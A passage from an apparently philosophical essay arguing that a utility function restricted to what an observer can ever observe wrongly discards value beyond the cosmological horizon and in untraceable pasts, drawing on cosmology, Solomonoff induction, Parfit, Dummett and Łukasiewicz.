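Cosmology offers a clearer example than the oil-spill surveys, whose respondents could still read about the next spill. People could settle a galaxy so distant that the expansion of space would prevent their messages from ever reaching Earth. An observer on Earth would see the same things whether the settlers flourished or suffered, so the predictive quotient merges the two histories.

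### How far a signal can travel

Groups of galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches. The scale factor, a(t), measures this stretching. It equals 1 today and was smaller in the past. The comoving distance between two groups is their ordinary distance divided by the scale factor, and it stays roughly constant as the universe expands. The distances below are comoving, so they equal today's ordinary distances.

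The future light cone of an event contains every place and time that a signal from the event could reach. Its past light cone contains every place and time from which a signal could have reached it. In a year, light crosses one light year of ordinary distance, which is 1/a(t) light years of comoving distance. Light that sets out at time t₀ can therefore never cover more than

D = c ∫ dt/a(t), taken from t₀ to the infinite future.

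If the integral is infinite, a signal eventually reaches every galaxy, but if it is finite, the signal never gets past D. By symmetry, an event at t₀ farther away than D will never be visible here, so D is the distance to our event horizon at t₀. As Ellis explains in *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*, a universe that expands forever has an event horizon if and only if the integral converges.

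In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion accelerates because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy with a constant density. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that all large distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If this steady doubling had already begun, light leaving today would cover 8.65 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on:

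8.65 + 4.33 + 2.16 + … = 17.3 billion light years.

The true figure is 16.5 billion, because matter still adds to the expansion rate. In a universe with matter but no dark energy, a(t) grows in proportion to t^(2/3). The integral then grows in proportion to t^(1/3), without limit, so there is no event horizon.

| Radius around Earth, in billions of light years | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 8.25 | The farthest place that could answer a signal sent today |
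| 16.5 | The event horizon, the farthest place a signal sent today could reach |
| 46.4 | The farthest matter whose light could have reached us by now |
| 62.9 | The farthest matter whose light will ever reach an observer who stays here |
| 79.4 | The farthest matter that a traveller from here could ever see |

The affectable region, everything within 16.5 billion light years, contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable region contains about 400 billion, so we can see far more than we can ever affect. About three galaxies leave the affectable region each year.

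Some galaxies inside the event horizon already recede faster than light, but a signal can still reach them because the expansion also carries the signal outwards. Davis (2026) notes in *The Expanding Universe* that the galaxies now crossing the event horizon have a redshift of about 1.8, so their light reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. We see these galaxies as they were billions of years ago and will never see them as they are today.

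### Why seven eighths of the region can never answer

Consider a light signal that leaves today for a galaxy at distance *d*. Light setting out now can cover 16.5 billion light years in total. The outward trip uses up *d* of this, and the reply needs another *d*, so the reply gets home only if

2*d* < 16.5, or *d* < 8.25 billion light years.

A sphere of half the radius has one eighth of the volume, so nobody who stays here can receive a reply from the other seven eighths of the affectable region. Ord calculates that the whole region holds 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion. Using the unrounded figure, we could affect about 15 billion galaxies without ever being able to observe the result.

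Something that happens today in one of these galaxies, 12 billion light years away, will eventually be visible from Earth. But a signal from us will take billions of years to get there, and by the time it has any effect, light leaving the galaxy will no longer be able to reach us.

The share is smaller for slower ships. A ship that travels at a constant fraction *f* of the speed of light can reach a distance of 16.5*f*, but its settlers can report their arrival only if they land within 16.5*f*/(1 + *f*). The share of the reachable volume from which they can never report back is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + *f*)³, which is 70 percent at half the speed of light and 25 percent at a tenth.

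Nearer colonies also reach a point after which Earth can never observe what happens there, but they reach it later. With Ord's values for the contents of the universe, settlers travelling at almost the speed of light to a galaxy 5 billion light years away would arrive in about 6 billion years. Light from roughly their first 14 billion years there would eventually reach Earth, but light from any later time never would. Every place outside the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours, eventually reaches this point.

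All this assumes an observer who listens forever, such as a very long-lived civilisation. A person with 60 years to live can get an answer only from places within 30 light years.

### The colony ship

The colonists in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* are travelling to a place beyond the cosmological horizon. Yudkowsky contrasts valuing the launch for their sake with believing that the ship "blips out of existence" before it arrives. This contrast turns on whether we believe the colonists will exist, but a founder of the colony who is certain they will still has to decide how much their lives count.

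Suppose a ship travels at almost the speed of light to a destination 12 billion light years away. On Ord's figures, the settlers land about 22 billion years after launch. For the first 5 billion years or so after launch, people at home can still send them something useful, such as a medical discovery. Any signal sent later will never reach the colony.

The ship can report back for longer, until nearly 12 billion years after the launch. Throughout the voyage, the event horizon around home shrinks in comoving terms while the ship moves outwards. They meet at 8.25 billion light years, and no message that the ship sends after this crossing will ever arrive. (Home continues to receive earlier messages, fainter and more widely spaced, without end.)

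Now suppose the founder translates a utility function onto the predictive quotient of the people at home:

- Before the launch, anyone can inspect the ship. A sound hull and a cracked one lead to different observations, so they belong to different classes.
- During the first part of the flight, the two cases stay in separate classes as long as the crack could show up in a message that reaches home.
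- After the crossing, they merge. So do a thriving colony and a dead one.

The settlers reach their new home only after they cross the horizon. The quotient distinguishes good conditions from bad ones on the ship, but it stops doing so before the colony exists.

Suppose a thriving colony has a utility of 100 and a dead one 0. Sending a plain ship lowers utility by 20 and gives the colony a 0.5 chance of thriving. Adding a repair workshop lowers utility by another 10 and raises the chance to 0.9. An archive at home records that a ship left but not what it carried. The translated utility function assigns a fixed average of 50 to the class "a ship left and is now silent".

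| Plan | Chance that the colony thrives | True expected utility | Utility with the fixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ship | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain ship | 0.5 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Ship with workshop | 0.9 | 90 − 30 = 60 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

The founder should pay for the workshop, but the fixed average favours the plain ship. Although this average gives the settlers some weight, it stays the same however well they are equipped, so better equipment changes only the cost. As with the guard for the unseen painting, the remedy is to recompute the average for each plan.

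The archive's contents affect the founder's choice, although they do nothing for the settlers. If the archive also listed the cargo, the two ships would fall into separate classes with averages of 90 and 50, and the founder would choose correctly. Any precaution missing from the list would still count only as a drawback. If the archive burned and everybody forgot the launch, a silent colony would be in the same class as having no colony at all.

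### A stranger on a train

The same thing can happen on an ordinary journey. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her hopes and fears about achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again.

If he could never trace her or hear about her, he would observe the same things whether she succeeded or failed, so his predictive quotient would merge the two outcomes. Before getting off, he could write down the name of someone who might help her. With a fixed average, this would take him a minute and gain nothing.

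Would her success make Parfit's own life go better? He discusses a similar case in which he meets a stranger with a disease that everyone believes to be fatal. He wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit finds it implausible that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He uses the case to reject the theory that a person's life goes better whenever any of their desires is fulfilled.

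Yet he wanted the stranger to recover, and he could have had a reason to help. A theory of welfare is about what is good for a person, whereas a utility function ranks everything the person cares about. Someone can accept that the stranger's fate does not affect their own welfare and still prefer the history in which she recovers.

The founder of a colony may be in a different position from the passenger. Parfit also considers a theory on which only desires about one's own life count towards one's welfare. In his example, the lives of an exiled parent's children go badly, partly because of how he raised them, and he never learns of it. On this theory, their failures are bad for him because he wanted to be a successful parent. A colony that died because it lacked a workshop might be bad for its founder in the same way. But a stranger who contributed to the launch could care just as much about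 the settlers without their failure being bad for him in this way.

### Should concern stop where contact stops?

Some people think that concern should end at the horizon. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that you don't care about a photon sent into empty space once it leaves your light cone, because it will never affect you or anything that affects you. This may well be true if it means that the photon can no longer be good or bad for you, but it doesn't follow that you cannot care what happens to a ship full of people beyond the horizon.

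Another reader replied that nobody can interact with their future self either. People act on hunger so that their future self will have eaten, and on compassion so that someone else will feel better. The comparison is imperfect, because people will observe their own later meals but not the settlers' meals. It does show that a decision to help always aims at something the decision-maker has not yet seen.

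A more serious argument for the view is based on reciprocity. People who can help or harm one another have reason to agree on rules and keep to them. The settlers can neither repay the founder nor punish a broken promise, so the founder might owe them less under any such agreement. But the same reasoning would exclude everyone born after our deaths, and a founder who puts people in a dangerous place seems to take on more responsibility for them than for a passer-by. Even if the founder does owe the settlers less, that doesn't limit what the founder may want for them.

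The lack of replies does make it harder to help well. If nobody can learn which supplies past colonies needed, the founder should be less confident in the workshop. It might raise the colony's chance by only 10 percentage points instead of 40, which would barely justify its cost. The founder can account for this by adjusting the probabilities while still giving the settlers' lives their full value.

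Anyone who holds this view also has to specify which kind of contact matters. For several billion years after the launch, messages travel both ways. Then the ship can still report home, but nobody at home can help the settlers. After the ship crosses the horizon, neither side can send anything the other will receive. If concern ends when the founder can no longer help, the founder should still equip the ship properly, because that decision comes before the launch. (Whether it is harmless to ignore places already out of reach is a separate question.) A poorly equipped ship would be excusable only if concern required a possible reply. In that case, people 8 billion light years away would count fully, but people with the same needs would not count at all if they were 9 billion light years away.

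### If dark energy is fading

The position of this line depends on dark energy remaining constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant density corresponds to *w* = −1. If dark energy with a fixed *w* above −1 dominates the universe, the scale factor grows as t^p, where

p = 2 / (3(1 + *w*)).

The integral of 1/t^p converges only if p is greater than 1, which requires *w* to be below −1/3. The expansion accelerates only below this same value, so acceleration that lasts forever at a fixed *w* produces an event horizon. If *w* rises above −1/3 permanently and the expansion continues, the horizon disappears.

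In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, reported results suggesting that dark energy is weakening. The team had combined its map with data on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and on exploding stars called supernovae. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that the strength of the evidence depended on the supernova catalogue used, and that a later reanalysis weakened the most striking result. They merged two of the main catalogues into a sample of 2,884 supernovae.

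Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, analyse all six years of data from the now completed Dark Energy Survey, which used a telescope in Chile. The table gives each departure from constant dark energy in standard deviations (σ). Chance alone would produce a departure of 3σ or more about once in 370 times, and physicists usually ask for 5σ before announcing a discovery.

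| Data | Departure from constant dark energy |
|---|---|
| DESI, microwave background and one of three supernova catalogues (2025) | 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ |
| The 4.2σ combination after the supernova reanalysis and with more microwave data | 3.2σ |
| Dark Energy Survey alone (2026) | 2.2σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI and microwave background (2026) | 3.0σ |
| Merged supernova catalogue, maps of galaxies and microwave background (2026) | 3.1σ |

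The statistical methods differ somewhat, so small differences between the rows mean little. Abbott and colleagues still find 2.6σ when they leave out the supernovae, so the evidence does not rest on supernovae alone. But a Bayesian comparison by Camilleri and colleagues, which accounts for the extra freedom of a model with changing dark energy, favoured that model only weakly.

Other results raise doubts about the standard model. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports that the survey's four methods, combined, disagree with the microwave background at 2.8σ. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) says the survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory.

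Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh is very convinced by DESI's result, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. According to Scientific American's *Latest Dark Energy Study Suggests the Universe Is Even Weirder*, the physicist Daniel Green prefers to explain the data by the decay of dark matter. Dark energy can also weaken without ending the acceleration, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* reported in June 2026 that the acceleration continues.

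The measurements also say little about the distant future, on which the event horizon depends. The teams fit their data with the formula

*w*(a) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − a).

Camilleri and colleagues find best-fit values of −0.861 for *w*₀ and −0.60 for *w*ₐ. If the formula is extended into the future, *w* reaches −1/3 when the universe is about 1.9 times its present scale. Dark energy would then dwindle, matter would dominate again and there would be no event horizon. But the formula is a convenient straight-line summary of the past. The cosmologists Paul Steinhardt and Joshua Frieman told Scientific American that the straight line has no physical meaning.

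Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that dark energy fades so far that the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Ellis points out that an event horizon would exist in that case too, because time would end before light from some regions could arrive. A reply from the colony would then have to reach home before the collapse.

If the acceleration ends and the expansion goes on forever, a reply from a colony 12 billion light years away can eventually arrive. A civilisation that keeps listening can then tell a thriving colony from a dead one, so the two belong to different classes and the translation preserves the founder's preference. If dark energy is constant, the quotient puts both in the same class and the preference is lost.

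Suppose the founder's model allows for both possibilities and gives fading dark energy a probability *q*. The translated utility function counts the workshop's benefit of 40 only in the worlds where a reply can get home, so its expected benefit is 40*q*. Since the workshop costs 10, the founder should pay for it only if the chance of fading dark energy is above 25 percent. A new supernova catalogue could change this decision by changing *q*, even though the settlers would need the workshop just as much.

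## Whether simplicity favours dropping what cannot be observed

The founder of the colony assumed that the ship would still exist after it crossed the horizon. One might object that a simpler model would leave the ship out. According to Occam's razor, simpler theories are better, other things being equal, and the predictive quotient is by construction the smallest model that predicts everything the people at home will see. On this view, merging a thriving colony with a dead one would be ordinary good scientific practice.

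The objection depends on how one measures simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of things it postulates. The quotient minimises the number of states, which is neither. A colony beyond the horizon adds states to a model but requires no new principle or kind of thing.

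### A photon sent into a void

Yudkowsky's main example in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* is a photon sent towards one of the voids between superclusters. After a certain point, nothing that happens to the photon can affect Earth, and he asks whether it still exists.

We can model the void as a line of cells numbered outwards from Earth. The photon moves one cell at each step, with a small chance that dust scatters it straight back. Because space expands, light scattered back from beyond cell 1,000 never reaches Earth.

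| | The photon flies on | The photon vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| States of the outgoing photon | Unlimited | 1,001 |
| Law of motion | Move one cell outwards at each step | Move one cell outwards at each step, but delete the photon after cell 1,000 |
| Observations on Earth | The same | The same |

The second model is simpler if we count states, but the first is simpler if we measure the length of the law. The quotient also has 1,001 states, but its last state means "beyond cell 1,000 or gone" without specifying which, so it drops the photon without denying that the photon exists.

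Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns the length of a description into a probability. Take every computer program whose output begins with the observations so far, *x*, and give each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the probability of *x* is

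P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where *p* runs over those programs and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. No computer can carry out the whole sum, but it is easy to compare two programs. If the deletion clause takes 20 bits, the program in which the photon vanishes has about a millionth of the weight of the other. Later observations never change this ratio, because both programs predict them equally well.

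The amount of memory a program uses doesn't affect its weight. Minimum message length, a closely related method, shows why this is reasonable. Under this method, the best theory is the one that gives the shortest total message, consisting of the theory followed by the data encoded with its help. The size of the world a theory describes needn't add to the length of the theory, because an equation is the same length whether it governs one galaxy or a billion.

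Yudkowsky adds that a razor that penalised quantity would have been wrong repeatedly, because the universe keeps turning out to be bigger than people thought. But astronomers did eventually observe what such a razor would have wrongly rejected, so those cases are no evidence against a rule that drops only what nobody will ever observe.

A law that deletes things at the horizon must also specify whose horizon it means. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth and another 33 for one person. Ordinary laws of physics don't mention any planet. (A program that already contains the observer's location, in order to predict what the observer sees, could use it twice and avoid most of this cost.)

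### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of belief in something undetectable. The photon's continued flight is an implied invisible, because it follows from laws that the evidence supports. Anyone who believes those laws has already accepted that the photon flies on. An additional invisible is an extra event or law that nothing tested implies, such as a monster that eats this one photon, or a collision with a speck of dust that someone believes in for no particular reason. He recommends leaving additional invisibles at their prior probability, which may be tiny, without declaring them impossible.

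His later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* explains how such claims can be meaningful. Nobody can test the claim that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003, but it is still meaningful, and it is false. People can refer to a ship beyond the horizon because a chain of causes connects them to it. They saw the shipyard that built the ship, and laws they have tested elsewhere describe its motion beyond the horizon.

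The distinction helps more with some of the merged differences than with others. Tested laws imply that the ship goes on existing, but whether the colony thrives also depends on the ship's equipment and on luck, so the founder can only estimate the probability that it does. In the museum, both histories obey the same laws. A theft that left no trace is an additional invisible, and the curator can only estimate how often thieves swap paintings. Simplicity gives her good reason to believe some painting hangs behind the closed door, but it barely helps her decide which one.

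### Rees's argument by steps

Distant galaxies raise the same question without a ship. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Numerical Coincidences and 'Tuning' in Cosmology*, approaches them gradually:

1. Some galaxies are too faint for today's telescopes. Bigger telescopes will reveal many of them, and nobody treats them as unreal in the meantime.
2. The light of others has not had time to arrive. If the expansion were slowing down, it would arrive eventually, and a wait of billions of years differs only in degree from a wait of decades.
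3. Others will never be visible, because the expansion is accelerating. If a galaxy is invisible now, Rees argues, it hardly matters whether it would appear after a trillion years or never.

A series of small steps proves little by itself, since small steps also lead from red to orange. For prediction, the third step differs in kind from the others. An observer who waits long enough will see the galaxies in the first two groups but not those in the third, so the observer's quotient keeps facts about the first two groups and drops facts about the third.

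It is hard to see how the third step could make the same difference to whether a galaxy exists, because which group a galaxy belongs to depends on how space expands from now on. If dark energy fades, galaxies now in the third group may come into view. Anyone who accepts that galaxies in the second group exist but denies that those in the third do must hold that a galaxy's existence today depends on what dark energy does billions of years from now.

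Rees then takes a fourth step, to galaxies in universes that began with separate big bangs. Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, objects to this step. He agrees that matter extends beyond the edge of what we can see. The region just outside that edge is continuous with the region inside and largely shares its causal origin, so we can infer what it is like. We can't make the same inference about a disconnected universe, because it is not continuous with ours and shares no common cause with it.

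Ellis's objection fits Yudkowsky's distinction. Tested physics implies that there are galaxies just past the horizon, but other universes are so far an additional assumption. Rees accepts that belief in them should depend on a well-supported theory. He thinks we would have good reason to believe in many big bangs if a future theory predicted them and also explained, for instance, why there are three kinds of neutrinos. Ellis and Rees therefore disagree largely about how far one may extend a theory beyond its tests, and neither thinks that being unobservable makes something unreal.

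### Initial conditions

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that laws alone predict nothing. A simulation of the universe also needs the starting position of every quark, and those positions are as much a part of the description as the laws. Yudkowsky concedes that extra quarks do count if the predictions depend on their exact positions.

The objection could reverse the result. Suppose specifying the initial arrangement of matter outside the horizon takes a million bits. A program that deletes everything at the horizon needs 20 bits for the deletion clause but avoids the million.

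But Solomonoff's formula adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the observations. Let *N* be the length of everything else in the program and *M* the million bits for the outside. There are 2^*M* possible arrangements outside, each with its own program of length *N* + *M*, and all of these programs predict the same observations here. Their combined weight is

2^*M* × 2^−(*N* + *M*) = 2^−*N*,

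compared with 2^−(*N* + 20) for the program with the deletion clause. It is therefore still about a million times as probable that something is out there, although each particular arrangement is extremely improbable. That is roughly the founder's situation, since she can be confident that the distant region exists without knowing what happens in it.

This reply does not work for a rule that selects a single program. In its basic form, Hutter's rule chooses the shortest combination of a program for the world and a program that extracts the observer's experience from it. That rule would choose the truncated universe unless the outside also had a short description. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* argues that the whole universe may have one, however complicated it looks, just as a billion zeros have a far shorter description than a billion random digits. *Is the Universe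 Really So Simple?* questions whether this is the kind of information physics deals with. Minimum message length avoids the problem differently, because the message has to encode only observed data. A law that gives probabilities for the unseen arrangement doesn't have to list it.

### Theories about observations alone

A more radical way to shorten a theory is to leave out the world and describe only the observations. Hutter regards the observer's stream of data as the only evidence, and calls everything built on it "imagination". Yet his own method usually favours theories that include a world. He compares two models of the planets, using the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Earth-centred model describes the tables fairly directly. The Sun-centred model needs an extra step to convert its positions into what people on Earth see, but it is the better theory if it shortens the description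 of the planets' motions by more than this step adds. He guesses that a crude program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes. The bits needed to locate an observer are negligible by comparison.

This doesn't rule out a shorter theory of observations. *Law without law* (2017) starts from one, postulating that a version of Solomonoff's formula gives the chances of an observer's next observation. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, which develops this view, the external world appears only as an approximate description. But such a theory need not be limited to a single observer. The settlers would have observations too, so one could still ask how their lives go.

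Another objection is that a program can predict the founder's observations without containing any settlers. In Hutter's set-up, the world program runs only until it has written the bit that the observer program has to read, so it might never compute the colony. But the program is a way of writing down a law, and what the law implies does not depend on how much of it anyone computes. The rules of multiplication fix the product of two numbers even if nobody has ever multiplied them. A harder objection to answer is that a program written in terms of particles does not label any of them as people. Somebody still has to identify the settlers among the particles, which is the original problem of translation, and a short program does not solve it.

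The million-to-one ratio itself can also be challenged. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the method's predictions provably converge on the true probabilities if a computable process generates the data. The proof requires every such process to have some weight, but not shorter programs to have more. Since the two photon programs make identical predictions, no theorem about successful prediction can be a reason to prefer either one. The ratio also depends on the choice of computer. On a machine with a built-in instruction for deleting things at the horizon, the program with the vanishing photon could be the shorter one.

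*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) likewise treats the razor as an effective strategy for learning, which is different from believing that the world has a short description. In *Occam's Razor* (2016), Cosma Shalizi, who helped prove that causal states are minimal, doubts that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

One reply is that adding a claim to a theory can never make it more probable. This works against "Odin created physics as we know it", an example from the LessWrong post *The Strong Occam's Razor*, because that theory is ordinary physics plus Odin. It doesn't work against the vanishing photon, because both photon theories agree up to the horizon and each then adds its own claim about what happens beyond it.

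A better reply is that ordinary prediction relies on a preference for simplicity. Hutter notes that every theory has rivals that match it up to some date and then diverge. People who expect the laws of physics to hold tomorrow already prefer a uniform law to one with an arbitrary exception, and they need a reason to stop doing so at the horizon. The cases differ somewhat, because tomorrow's observations can correct a mistaken choice, while nothing will ever correct a mistake about the photon. That is a reason for less confidence, but not for treating both theories as equally likely.

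### Existence relative to an observer

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay rejected the question. He held that existence is a relation between things, so the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once the two can no longer interact. He said it was "utterly irrelevant" whether the photon exists relative to anything else.

Another reader asked whether passengers on the ship should worry that the Earth will disappear during their journey. By the first reader's definition it does disappear, relative to them, yet nobody on Earth notices anything. The definition changes only how people on each side may describe the other. The founder can accept it and say that she wants the settlers to flourish relative to one another. Calling that irrelevant is a claim about what matters, which a definition of existence cannot establish.

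### From belief to value

*The Strong Occam's Razor* tries to use people's values to support the belief. Suppose pressing a button seals a victim in the 50-year torture box and sends it beyond the horizon. Under ordinary physics the torture takes place, but under a rival theory the victim vanishes as soon as the box closes. No observation will ever distinguish the theories, but the post suggests that anyone reluctant to press the button already thinks ordinary physics is more likely.

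The post's author admits that this moves illegitimately from values to facts. The reluctance to press is also weak evidence of belief, because if the torture has a utility of −50, even a 50% chance of it is worth −25, which is reason enough not to press. The belief affects the choice only if pressing brings some benefit. With a benefit of 30, someone who thinks the two theories equally likely expects −25 + 30 = 5 and presses. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the victim vanishes expects about −20 and refuses.

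Both calculations take the −50 as given, and description length does not determine it. Someone can be sure that the photon keeps travelling and not care about it. Two founders can agree on how likely the colony is to thrive, while one values a thriving colony far above a dead one and the other gives both the same utility. The second founder has made no mistake about physics or probability. Simplicity gives both founders a reason to believe that the settlers will exist, but the first founder's reason to pay for the workshop also depends on her caring what happens to them.

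## Past facts that leave no present trace

In 1826 a man poisons his aunt. The doctor blames a fever, the man never tells anybody, and in time the body, the bottle and every other effect of the poison disappear. Two centuries later, the world is exactly as it would have been if she had died of a fever, so the predictive quotient of anyone alive now merges the two histories.

Realists about the past hold that "He poisoned her" is true or false even if no evidence remains either way. If they are right, the two histories differ and a utility function can rank one above the other. Anti-realists hold that a statement about the past cannot be true unless something supports it. Their view would justify merging the two histories far better than simplicity does, because the translation would erase no difference.

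Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) gives a reason to distinguish past events from present evidence. It is logically possible, he wrote, that the world sprang into being five minutes ago with a population that "remembered" an unreal past. He raised this possibility, without endorsing it, to show that no memory or record logically guarantees the event it seems to record. There is still good reason to reject the five-minute world, since its fossils and diaries would agree with one another only by coincidence. In the aunt's case, there is no such reason to reject either the poisoning or the fever, because both obey the same laws and lead to the same present.

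### Łukasiewicz's consolation

In "On Determinism", the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz made truth about the past depend on the present. The text began as his inaugural lecture as rector of the University of Warsaw in 1922. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014), he kept reworking it until 1946, and it appeared only in 1961, after his death. His main concern was freedom. He thought that if it is already true today that a woman will sail tomorrow, she cannot do otherwise, so he gave such predictions a third truth value, "possible" (½), between true (1) and false (0).

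At the end of the lecture he treated the past in the same way. Only the part of the future that present causes already determine is real now, so only the part of the past that is still active in its effects is real now. Once an event's effects have run out, so that even an omniscient mind could not infer it from the present, we can no longer say that it happened, only that it was possible. Łukasiewicz welcomed this. Everyone has times of suffering and guilt, and he thought we may believe that these too will pass out of reality, even if only after our deaths. (If physics never lets an effect run out completely, nobody will receive this consolation.)

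The argument assumes that statements about the future need a third truth value, which is doubtful. If it is true that the woman will sail, then she will, but it doesn't follow that she has to. According to the encyclopedia, William of Ockham also considered a third value but saw no need to give up the usual two to defend freedom. One can also accept an open future and reject the symmetry between past and future. On the growing block theory, for example, past and present things exist but future things do not.

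The third value also gives odd results when statements are combined. In Łukasiewicz's system, "*p* and *q*" takes the lower of the two values and "*p* or *q*" the higher. If "He poisoned her" has the value ½, so does "He did not poison her". "He poisoned her or he did not", which ought to be certain, then counts as no more possible than the contradiction "He poisoned her and he did not", because both have the value ½.

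*Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?* (Woleński, 2018) discusses an apparent conflict between three claims: nobody can change the past, people can partly influence the future, and every proposition is either true or false. Łukasiewicz gave up the third claim to protect people's influence over the future. His conclusion about the past seems to require giving up the first claim too, because it allows a settled event to become unsettled.

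### Dummett's argument from how we learn language

Michael Dummett's "The Reality of the Past" (1969) reaches anti-realism from a theory of meaning. Dummett was exploring the position, and admitted that he felt a strong pull towards realism. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. To understand a statement is to know what would make it true.
2. People learn this, and show that they know it, by responding to circumstances they can recognise.
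3. For statements about the past, the circumstances that people can recognise are memories, documents and other evidence available when they speak.
4. Nobody could therefore have learned, or could show that they grasp, a condition for truth that might hold without any such evidence.
5. So a statement about the past cannot be true if no evidence for it is available.

The main objection appeals to what Dummett called the truth-value link. Besides learning to judge evidence, speakers learn how the tenses are related. "It is raining" is true today if and only if "It rained a year ago" will be true a year from today. Anyone who understands the first sentence can use the link to work out what would make the second true, without considering evidence. In 1826 a witness at the bedside could have said truly, "He is poisoning her," so by the link, "He poisoned her" is true now.

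Dummett's anti-realist accepts the link, because tenses would make no sense without it, but denies that it supports realism. People always apply the link at a particular time, using the evidence they have then. Someone standing in the rain can say that "It rained a year ago" will be true next year, whatever happens to the records. Next year, if no evidence remains, a speaker will have no grounds for calling that sentence true, or for saying that anybody stood in the rain. Realists want to compare the two days from outside time, which the anti-realist says nobody can do.

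This reply makes anti-realism consistent, but it doesn't make premise 2 convincing. A child learns "behind" from objects she can walk around, and then easily understands that a painting hangs behind a door nobody can open. We can extend "a year ago" in the same way, from cases with evidence to cases without it.

Dummett later dropped the requirement that evidence survive. In *Truth and the Past* (2004) he still tied truth to possible verification, but it was enough that someone suitably placed at the time could have verified the statement. A chemist at the bedside could have tested the aunt's medicine, so on this view her two possible deaths remain distinct. By the same standard, there is a fact about how the settlers beyond the cosmological horizon live, because an observer in their colony could see it.

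### If only the present exists

Presentists face the problem because they hold that only present things exist. Eternalists hold that past and future things exist too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presentism* (2018) describes a conflict between presentism and two other attractive claims: that there are objective truths about the past, and that something that exists makes each of them true. An eternalist can say that the events of 1826 make it true that the nephew poisoned his aunt, but a presentist has to find something that exists now that makes it true, or explain why nothing is needed.

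John Bigelow proposed that the world now has properties such as *having contained dinosaurs*. A property like this would distinguish the aunt's two histories without being a trace, since no instrument could detect it. Critics find such properties suspicious because they seem to concern more than how the world is now, and object that a truth about dinosaurs ought to depend on dinosaurs. Other presentists hold that a past-tense statement is true because of how things were, even though nothing that exists now makes it true.

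Markosian (2012), in *The Truth About the Past and the Future*, takes a more drastic view, on which a past-tense sentence is true only if present facts and the laws of nature guarantee it. If they allow both a past with the poisoning and a past without it, "Two centuries ago he was poisoning her" and "Two centuries ago he was not poisoning her" are both false. Markosian applies this even to a physical version of Russell's example. If the laws gave some chance that every particle in the universe appeared from nothing five minutes ago, it would not be true that his readers existed before then.

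His rules nevertheless keep a version of the truth-value link. He evaluates tensed sentences along routes, which are complete possible courses of history. Every route through the moment of the poisoning contains it, so it is true at that moment that in two centuries the poisoning will have happened two centuries earlier. But once the traces have gone, routes without the poisoning also pass through the present, so the plain statement that he poisoned her is not true. Markosian rejects the kind of rule that would allow us to infer the plain statement from the prediction.

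### How much evidence survives

In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end. He acknowledged the difficulty posed by facts that seem lost for good, such as the contents of the lost books of the ancients and "buried secrets". He answered that, for any clear question, we cannot assume that enough investigation would fail to settle it. He pointed out that a few years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected us to learn what distant stars are made of.

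Peirce's answer is good advice for researchers, but it doesn't help with the aunt, because the example leaves nothing to find. His answer is more useful as a warning against deciding too early that a real case is like hers. Philosophers of science disagree about how common such cases are.

Derek Turner, in "Local Underdetermination in Historical Science" (2005), argued that our best theories often imply that natural processes have destroyed evidence of the past. Soft tissue rots, and heat and pressure transform rocks. Physicists can manipulate electrons they cannot see to produce new effects, but palaeontologists cannot do this with dinosaurs. In *Making Prehistory* (2007), Turner gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something we may never know. Three years later, researchers found pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers and concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx*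 had a reddish-brown striped tail. Turner later returned to the example in "A Second Look at the Colors of the Dinosaurs". Most dinosaur fossils preserve no feathers, however, so many of the original questions remain open.

Carol Cleland is more optimistic. Drawing on work by David Lewis, she argues that an event usually leaves many more traces than anyone needs to identify it. A broken window scatters hundreds of pieces of glass, and a few are enough to show what happened. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago left a crater, a layer of iridium and deformed quartz grains. Such an event is redundant in the sense Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent, because one can infer it from any of several separate parts of the present.

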